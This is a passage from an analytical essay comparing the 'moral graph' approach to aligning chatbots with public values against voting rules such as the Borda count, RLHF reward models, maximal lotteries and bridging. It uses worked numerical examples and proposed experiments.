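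Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, raise a similar concern about using language models to summarise public consultations. The biases of human summarisers tend to cancel out over many documents, whereas one model's biases can spread through all of them. One remedy for the moral graph would therefore be to give each reader a different story about the same pair, written by authors who work separately. If the stories' faults were unrelated, a majority vote of 15 readers would again be right 79% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 would be right 98% of the time. Fifteen stories from the same model would help less, because they could share its biases.

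A shared story can still be better than none. If people who read no story were right only 52% of the time, the majority in a group of 15 would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 72% in the table. Doing without the story would take a much larger group, but the majority among 1,001 such people would be right about 90% of the time.

### How far a model's text can move a vote

A story can decide a vote by persuading only a minority of readers. Suppose some readers vote the way the story suggests, and the rest judge for themselves with 60% accuracy. If the story is misleading and more than a sixth of readers follow it, fewer than half will be right. A large group will then almost certainly get the answer wrong.

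Recent research on moral persuasion doesn't establish how large this share is. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) tested whether counterarguments from a language model could change people's judgments in two dilemmas. In one, pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge. The researchers expected more people to change their minds about the switch than about the footbridge, but the difference wasn't significant. They also cite earlier work suggesting that people give others' advice about 20% to 30% of the weight in their own judgments. This measure differs from the share of people who would change their vote, but it makes a sixth seem possible.

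People in that experiment made a judgment before they saw an argument against it, but participants in the moral graph trial read the story before answering about the pair, so they had no earlier answer to defend.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes two obstacles to this kind of persuasion. It cites research in which reasoned arguments without emotional resonance often fail to change moral positions, and it notes that many people distrust advice from algorithms. A first-person story about someone worn out by routines who then gets excited about astronomy may avoid both obstacles, because it appeals to feeling and reads like real experience. The paper also treats lasting change as the test of meaningful persuasion. A vote on an arrow doesn't require lasting change, since participants cast it right after reading, and it would stay in the graph even if the story's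 effect wore off by evening.

Edelman and Klingefjord recognise the danger in a different setting. They hope that a superintelligent AI could one day propose new values and arrows for people to check, but only if moral reasoning is hard to fake, so that the AI can't make arbitrary moves between values sound good. The 2023 trial already depended on this condition because GPT-4 did the writing.

### Whether expertise rises to the top

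Klingefjord and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the graph finds better values as more people join. They used a language model to search the abortion conversations for participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, and treated this experience as a sign of expertise. The search found 60 such conversations, which produced 20 different values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of the conversations. As the researchers added arrows from more participants, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

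This is the result one would hope for, but it concerns a single card in a single scenario. Any card that ends up first will probably have climbed, because all cards start out equal. Expertise is one possible reason this card won. Another is that GPT-4 linked many lesser cards to it, which would raise its PageRank score whether or not the card was wise.

If a third of the 500 people chose the abortion scenario, the 60 experienced participants made up more than a third of that group. Because the system matched stories to people's own cards, many of those who submitted "Informed Autonomy" probably voted on arrows close to it. The success of "Informed Autonomy" might partly reflect their own votes.

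The experts did not agree either, since almost four in five of these conversations produced some other value. Klingefjord and colleagues define an expert value as one articulated by somebody with the relevant experience. The participant who submitted "Religious Adherence" said that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, so she probably counted as an expert too. If the scenario had about 28 values, a third of the total, then about 20 were expert values, and a winner drawn at random would have had a 70% chance of being one.

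A better test would use about 20 scenarios, each with a group of people whose experience others lack, such as hospice nurses for breaking bad news. Before anyone voted on stories, the researchers would find the card most overrepresented among the experienced people and pair it with a card that equally many other participants had submitted. Only people without the experience would vote, and both cards would appear in the same number of stories, by several authors. If experience made no difference, the experienced group's card would rank higher in about half the scenarios, and would do so in 15 or more of the 20 only about 2% of the time. Comparing PageRank with a simple vote count on the same data would show whether PageRank helps.

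Success would mean that outsiders can recognise what experienced people have learned. It would not establish that the experienced people were right.

If designers knew how reliable each person was, they could also weight the votes. Young explains that the most accurate rule gives each voter a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the voter's probability of being right, so someone who is right 90% of the time gets about 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time. His example is a central bank committee, whose members have track records on inflation, but nobody has a comparable record of judging whether curiosity is wiser than discipline.

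### Whether there is anything to be right about

All these calculations assume that one answer is correct. Many people doubt that moral questions have a single correct answer, and Young himself says that people sometimes disagree because their values differ, not because someone is mistaken.

Jury theorems don't require moral facts to exist independently of human beings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, facts that a society constructs are enough, provided they are settled before the group decides. For the theorems to apply to the moral graph, "wiser" therefore can't just mean whatever participants approve at the end of the process. If it did, the majority would be right by definition, and its accuracy would be uninformative.

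A better candidate, based on Klingefjord and colleagues' definition of wisdom, is whether someone who has learned to choose by the new value still needs the old one. Researchers could check this by following parents who moved from discipline to curiosity and asking them a year later whether they still needed discipline. Comparing their answers with the votes of people who had only read the story would also give an estimate of *p*.

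But this fact can differ between people. Suppose 60% of participants approve the arrow from discipline to curiosity. There may be one correct answer that the other 40% missed, or everyone may be right about themselves, and 40% really would still need discipline. The votes are the same in both cases. The minority has a reason to defer to the majority if it made a mistake, but not if it is right about itself, in which case fairness matters again.

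Majority voting on two options is still defensible in that case. If everyone has the same amount at stake, it leaves the fewest people on the losing side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if some people have more at stake, total benefit is greatest when votes are weighted by stakes. A woman who may face an abortion decision could therefore deserve a vote that counts for more, even if she is no better a judge than anyone else. Lazar and Manuali argue that a procedure for reconciling conflicting values has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, so that the losers have a reason to accept the result. A direct vote comes closer to meeting these requirements than a vote on a story written by a model.

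Taylor replies to the doubt about moral facts that one can justify a step without a final standard, by showing that it corrects an error or omission in the earlier view. If he is right, a vote on an arrow can be correct or mistaken even though no true ranking of all values exists, and Condorcet's theorem can apply to that vote. Young's method cannot apply, because it estimates a true ranking. Even if each step is correct, that does not justify passing votes along a chain, as the example of the doctors showed.

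## Comparison with voting rules proposed for AI alignment

Where people differ because their values differ, and not because some of them are mistaken, the rule for combining their judgments decides whose judgment a chatbot follows. Researchers have proposed several such rules for AI, and even a simple profile can divide them:

| People | Wisest | Second | Least wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | X | Y | Z |
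| 49 | Y | Z | X |

If everyone judges every pair, and their wisdom judgments follow these rankings, then anyone who ranks X above Y will say that a person who moved from Y to X became wiser.

A Borda count that awards two points for first place, one for second and none for last gives Y 149 points, X 102 and Z 49. Majority rule picks X, which beats each of the others by 51 to 49.

The moral graph's winner depends on the version of the procedure. Under the 2023 filters, 49% is surely a substantial minority, so no arrow connects X to Y or Z. All 100 people judge Y wiser than Z, so the only arrow runs from Z to Y. With a damping factor of 0.85, PageRank gives Y a score of 1.85 and X and Z 1 each, so Y wins, and X, which most people consider wisest, ties with Z, which nobody puts first.

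Under the 2024 rule, a bare majority is enough to create an arrow. X receives arrows from both Y and Z and wins with a score of about 2.64, against 1.43 for Y and 1 for Z. With complete judgments, a value that beats every other value always wins under this rule.

### Ordinary training as a Borda count

Developers commonly train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a score that predicts those comparisons. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, predicts that the share of people who prefer *a* to *b* is

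*e*^*r*(*a*) / (*e*^*r*(*a*) + *e*^*r*(*b*))

where *r* is the reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that fitting this formula ranks the options by Borda count, provided that there are enough comparisons and that any option can receive any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher reward means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards put the options in the order of their actual win rates, which are their Borda scores.

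In the example, the average win rates are 74.5% for Y, 51% for X and 24.5% for Z. The best-fitting reward for Y is about 0.71 higher than for X, so the model predicts that 67% of people prefer Y to X, but only 49% do. A single score per option can't represent a case where everyone prefers Y to Z but X narrowly beats both.

Y wins the Borda count only because Z is an option. Without Z, X wins by 51 to 49. The 2023 moral graph has the same weakness. Without Z, the graph has no arrows, so X and Y tie, and adding Z makes Y the winner. Both methods give Y credit for beating Z, even though nobody would choose Z.

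Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 51 supporters of X pretend to prefer Z to Y, the Borda scores become 102 for X, 100 for Z and 98 for Y, so X wins. The same lie would remove the only arrow from the 2023 graph and leave all three values tied.

Developers can change the winner without collecting new data. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers first replace the answers to each comparison with the majority's answer. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win. X wins two and Y wins one, so the chatbot would learn to prefer X.

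Training also inherits the Borda count's sensitivity to near-copies, and language models readily produce many wordings of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives a response less weight the more responses lie near it in the embedding space. The moral graph could use this correction, since its system already places cards in such a space. Four cards for bluntness would then share roughly one card's weight instead of each adding a full walker to PageRank. But someone would have to decide which differences between texts matter.

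### The grant that most students don't need

Siththaranjan and colleagues focus mainly on *hidden context*, their term for anything that affects people's answers but isn't available to the reward model. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who mostly come from well-off families. Most of them don't want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This slightly helps the majority and badly harms the students who depend on such aid.

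Suppose 80% of the students are well off and each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10. Mentioning the grant brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 but loses the vote four to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when some of the context is hidden, no method that uses only comparisons can always rank options correctly by average benefit.

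A moral graph records some of this context, because an arrow can apply only "when a student may struggle to pay for college". It doesn't record participants' own circumstances, such as their incomes. The question participants are asked may matter more than the context recorded. A well-off student who doesn't want to read about grants might still agree that an adviser became wiser by learning to ask what a student can afford. Any voting rule, including a Borda count, could use that answer.

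### Reward models that overrule everyone

The Borda result assumes that each response can have its own score. A real reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, so it works from their features. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They prove that training with Bradley–Terry and many similar formulas can violate both the Pareto condition and *pairwise majority consistency*. The second condition requires the model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can represent it. In the example, that ranking is X, Y, Z.

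An example adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how a model's scores can contradict even one person's preferences. Suppose the model scores responses for detail and warmth, and the person gives detail a weight of 0.5 and warmth a weight of 1. Response A is one unit more detailed than B. Response C is 0.01 units warmer than B and 0.01 units less detailed, so the person slightly prefers C to B.

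If the overall size of the model's weights is limited, training puts almost all the weight on detail, because that predicts both of A's wins most confidently. The model then scores C below B. When many people give feedback, their disagreements can have the same effect as the limit, because training penalizes a large gap between two scores whenever somebody prefers the lower-scoring response.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the Pareto condition can still fail with more flexible reward models, such as polynomials of any fixed degree or simple neural networks of limited size. Linear models satisfy the condition, under some further assumptions, if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the responses in each pair are equally far apart, though they may still go against majorities. Ge and colleagues instead design a new rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality,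 which meets both the Pareto and majority conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) relaxes the linear model to investigate the trade-offs of imposing these conditions.

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest fitting a reward model to preferences derived from the moral graph. Such a model could reverse a unanimous arrow for the same reason that the model above ranked B above C. So even if the graph satisfied the Pareto condition, the chatbot might not.

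### Choosing by lottery

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, recommend a rule that avoids scores altogether, partly because it respects majorities. A *maximal lottery* assigns each option a probability so that no other lottery beats it on average. To compare two lotteries, one draws an option from each and finds the margin between the two options in people's votes. In the paper's example, three of five people put blue first, but the Borda count picks red. The maximal lottery always picks blue, just as it always picks X in the example with 100 people.

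When majorities form a cycle at the top, the lottery divides the probability among the options in it. In the cycle among the doctors' values, pacing the news defeated telling everything by 60 votes, keeping company defeated pacing the news by 30, and telling everything defeated keeping company by 10. With three options in a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The chatbot would therefore keep the patient company 60% of the time, tell everything 30% of the time, and pace the news 10% of the time.

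This reflects the unresolved disagreement without arbitrarily choosing an arrow to delete. But it uses telling everything three times as often as pacing the news, even though 80% of people judged pacing wiser. It also leaves the treatment of a frightened patient to chance.

Developers can approximate a maximal lottery through *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a chatbot against versions of itself. The goal is a way of responding that people prefer at least half the time against any opponent. Halpern and colleagues explain that this gives exactly the maximal lottery for a single prompt and a limited set of responses, if nothing keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. Adding exact copies of an option doesn't affect the lottery, but adding copies that differ even slightly can.

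The rule makes no allowance for close votes. X always wins even though 49 people put it last, and Y would always win if two of X's supporters switched to the other ranking. How often real judgments form cycles also matters when choosing a rule, because the lottery is just majority rule when there is no cycle at the top. Invented examples can't show how common cycles are.

Another way to choose between voting rules is to compare their *distortion*. A rule's distortion is the average benefit of the best option divided by the average benefit of the option the rule picks, in the worst case consistent with people's answers. Suppose the 51 supporters of X get 0.10 from X and 0.09 from Y, while the other 49 get 0 from X and 1 from Y. Majority rule picks X, with an average benefit of about 0.05, which is less than a tenth of the 0.54 that Y would give. With the same votes, Y would be the bad choice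 if X's supporters cared a great deal and the others hardly at all.

According to Halpern and colleagues, Gölz and colleagues (2025) calculated how large this loss can be when each person answers one comparison according to a Bradley–Terry model, where η measures how reliably people choose the option that benefits them more. When η is large, a maximal lottery has a distortion of at most about η/2, and no rule that uses only these anonymous answers can guarantee less. Ordinary training has a worst-case distortion of at least about η, and perhaps as much as a multiple of η². More reliable answers increase the worst-case distortion because they hide how strongly people feel. A large majority suggests strong preferences if people who barely care answer almost at random, but not if they always pick the option they slightly prefer.

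With only one comparison from each person, a procedure can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong, opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of voter. The 2023 trial collected three judgments from each participant, but the procedure counts the votes on each arrow separately, so it doesn't use the relationships between one person's answers.

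### Agreement across groups

Polis is an online platform where participants submit statements and vote on one another's. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI used it in 2023 to draw up principles for a chatbot. Klingefjord and colleagues, who propose a competing method, call this approach *bridging* because it favours statements supported across different groups over those with the most total votes.

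Suppose everyone in the example approves of their top two values. All 100 people approve of Y, while X and Z each have only one group's approval, so bridging picks Y. If people approve only of their favourite, no value bridges the groups. The same opinions can therefore produce a winner or no winner, depending on how people interpret the question.

Edelman and Klingefjord call the moral graph a bridging result without any bridging mathematics, because it keeps only arrows that few people would reverse. The claim is reasonable for groups as large as Republicans and Democrats, since united opposition from either would be a substantial minority. But the method doesn't protect small groups. If 90 people accept an arrow and all 10 members of a religious minority think it points the wrong way, the arrow has 90% support and may well pass the filters. A rule that required support within each group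 would reject the arrow if the 10 were counted as a group.

Klingefjord and colleagues object that bridging rewards vague statements. The statements people agreed on in Collective Constitutional AI included that the AI should be fun and that it should always do the right thing. Two people who agree that the AI should always do the right thing may want opposite replies to the girl considering an abortion. A values card is more specific, although people who agree on a card can also disagree about the reply.

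The researchers also ran two Polis deliberations, each with 300 Americans, to compare with the moral graph trial. One repeated the Collective Constitutional AI exercise, and the other asked about the abortion scenario. Participants in the moral graph trial gave more favourable answers than the Polis participants to every survey question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy.

The second comparison is fairer because it uses a scenario from the trial, but it still provides little evidence about voting rules. Its Polis deliberation started from 25 first replies that people had given to the interviewing chatbot, before it asked what lay behind them. The moral graph process gave people an interview, a carefully worded card and three stories, while Polis gave them unedited opinions to vote on. People may have liked the moral graph process because a chatbot showed interest in them, regardless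 of what happened to their votes afterwards.

Halpern and colleagues mention two other approaches, generative social choice and an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, which use AI to help groups deliberate and reach shared positions. A new statement may give people something to agree on when the original options don't, as a third value may in a moral graph.

### What a minority gets

Proportional representation gives a group something it wants, whereas bridging can only let the group block what it dislikes. If a rule selects *k* values for *n* people, one natural requirement is that any value that is the favourite of at least *n*/*k* people is selected. With 100 people and five places, 20 people would be enough.

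Another approach gives groups a share of the chatbot's responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a method, which some of them developed in 2025, that fits several reward models and gives each a weight. For every pair of options, the models that rank one option above the other must have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer that option. In the example, every model must rank Y above Z, because everyone does. The models that rank X above Y must have 51% of the weight, and so must those that rank X above Z, so no model can rank X between Y and Z. The only solution gives 51% of the weight to the ranking X, Y, Z and 49% to Y, Z, X. If the chatbot picks a model at random for each response, according to these weights, the smaller group gets almost half the responses.

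Pairwise data aren't always enough to identify the groups so clearly. If half the people rank the options X, Y, Z and the other half Z, Y, X, every pair is evenly split. The same is true if half rank them Y, X, Z and half Z, X, Y. Y is nobody's favourite in the first population but is the favourite of half the people in the second. So a set of models can match all the comparisons and still misrepresent which options people like best.

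A moral graph does not guarantee a minority any share. PageRank passes the support of a value judged less wise to the value judged wiser, so the participant who submitted "Religious Adherence" added to the score of the winning card in that branch, whether or not she wanted to. If people disagree too much for an arrow to be drawn, a minority's value may stay in an unlinked branch with the lowest possible score. In the example, the 2023 filters leave even the majority's favourite in such a branch.

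A minority can't rely on the model's discretion in such conflicts, because nothing requires the model to use the minority's value. Keeping every undominated value would be a firmer commitment and would include both X and Y.

Whether a minority deserves a share depends on why it lost. Proportional rules would reserve a place for a mistaken value if enough people held it, even if they changed their minds on hearing a better one. A procedure based on wisdom could count only the people who still hold the value after hearing the alternative. Suppose 30 out of 100 people submit a value, then read the best case for moving to another value and the best case for moving back. If 10 accept the move, the other value already represents them. The 20 who still reject it would qualify for one of the five places.

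It is less clear how a chatbot should use several values once a voting rule has selected them. It could present a range of views, but Edelman and Klingefjord report that participants in the 2023 trial agreed that a bulleted list of viewpoints was less wise than helping people find mentors or explore their options. Picking a value at random could give two girls with the same question different advice. Matching the value to the user would bring back the separate models that the designers hoped to avoid.

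### The case against voting on values

Klingefjord and colleagues reject averaging and bridging because, like voting, these methods ignore context and cut off moral learning. They add that larger votes are cruder because they usually offer fewer options. They don't think markets or bargaining would work either. Markets mostly match two parties at a time, and bargaining is impractical for a large population because everyone must explain which trade-offs they would accept.

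Edelman and colleagues add that a preference ranking leaves out people's reasons. One group may put free speech first because it helps people find the truth, while another wants limits on harmful speech because it cares about dignity and safety. Their rankings make this look like a difference in taste, although each side could answer the other's reasons. Rankings also can't distinguish progress from mere change, so when a society turns against slavery, they record only a shift in preferences.

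These objections are mostly to what voters are usually asked, not to counting votes. A Borda count can be run separately for each context, and people can vote after they have heard reasons and changed their minds. The moral graph doesn't count reasons either. It also tends to favour compromise options. In the example, its 2023 filters discard every judgment except the one nobody disputes, so Y wins, as it does under the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues note that critics fault the Borda count for favouring bland options that nobody minds over distinctive ones that divide people. The same criticism can be made of a procedure that drops contested arrows.

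Voting theory can at least expose such effects. In a 2024 position paper, Conitzer and colleagues argue that the theory should guide how developers handle diverse human feedback. Ge and colleagues argue that when people legitimately differ, developers should state the conditions a fair rule must meet and check which rules meet them. Developers using ordinary training had not made such checks, and had in effect adopted the Borda count without debating whether they wanted it.

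But the conditions can't be chosen by theory alone. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, against Conitzer and colleagues, that leaving moral questions to a collective process only moves the moral decisions elsewhere. Someone still has to decide who takes part, how to find out what they think and how to combine their answers. Choosing an option because most people rank it first, or because nobody ranks it last, already involves a view about fairness.

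Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, calls these three decisions standing, measurement and aggregation, and describes how designers could abuse each one. They could admit only their allies, ask loaded questions or gerrymander the count. In a moral graph, a one-sided story would act as a loaded question, and defining contexts to separate a value from its rivals would be a kind of gerrymandering. A pollster can also ask loaded questions, so these dangers don't make voting rules better than moral graphs. But they weaken any claim that a process is neutral because the values came from the public.

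### The rules side by side

Each entry in the table applies when people have judged every pair, unless the entry refers to missing comparisons. "Preference training" means RLHF without the step that replaces answers with the majority answer.

| | Preference training | Nash learning | Cross-group approval | Several weighted reward models | Moral graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice in the 51/49 example | Y | X | Y, if people approve of their top two | X for 51% of responses, Y for 49% | Y with the 2023 filters, X with majority arrows |
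| Pareto condition | Holds for unrestricted scores, can fail in real reward models | Holds for the exact lottery | Can produce a tie if everyone approves of both options | Holds if the models match the data exactly | Can fail through deleted loops or missing comparisons |
| Near-duplicate options | Can change the winner | Exact copies are harmless, near-copies may not be | Little effect if people judge each option on its own | Divide a group's share among themselves | Can change the winner |
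| Majority winners | Can lose | Always win | Can lose | Get only a share | Can lose through filters or missing comparisons |
| Cycles | Turns them into a ranking or tie | Mixes the options | Don't arise, since people don't compare pairs | Keeps the conflicting rankings | Deletes the arrows |
| Minority representation | None guaranteed | None if there is a majority winner | A veto for groups that the system recognises | A share of responses | None guaranteed |
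| Context | The prompt, with other context hidden | The prompt, with other context hidden | Whatever the question specifies | The prompt, with other context hidden | A phrase on each arrow |
| Use of reasons | Not in the count | Not in the count | Only if a statement includes them | Not in the count | In the stories, but not in the count |

The first six rows mostly describe effects of the rules, since these effects would remain if everyone answered the same question. The last two rows concern what designers ask and record. Designers could attach a context to every comparison in preference training, or show people stories before a Borda count.

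The question raters are asked can matter a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained a reward model on each part in the same way, then tested both on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness judgments scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness judgments. The two parts may also have contained different kinds of conversation, so the instructions to raters may not explain the whole gap.

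An experiment could separate the two influences on a moral graph. Researchers would choose 20 contexts with four values cards each, and randomly assign each participant to one context and one of three groups. The first group would say which value in each pair they would prefer a chatbot to use. The second would say which value is wiser without reading a story, and the third would do the same after reading stories in both directions. All three groups could also answer "neither", which would count as half a vote for each value. With 100 people per group in each context, the study would need 6,000 participants, who would each judge six pairs.

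The researchers would then apply every rule to every group's answers. If two rules picked different values from the same answers, the difference would come from the rules. If one rule picked different values for two groups, the cause could be the question or chance. To tell which, the researchers would check whether the rule's picks differed more often between random halves of different groups than between random halves of the same group. They could also hide most of the answers and rerun the rules to see how much the moral graph's results depend on missing comparisons.

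If Klingefjord and colleagues are right that people agree more about wisdom than about preferences, the rules should pick the same value in more contexts for the third group than for the first. If the rules picked the same value for the third group in almost every context, designers could use whichever rule is easiest to explain. If the rules picked different values as often as they did for the first group, designers would still have to choose between X and Y after asking about wisdom.
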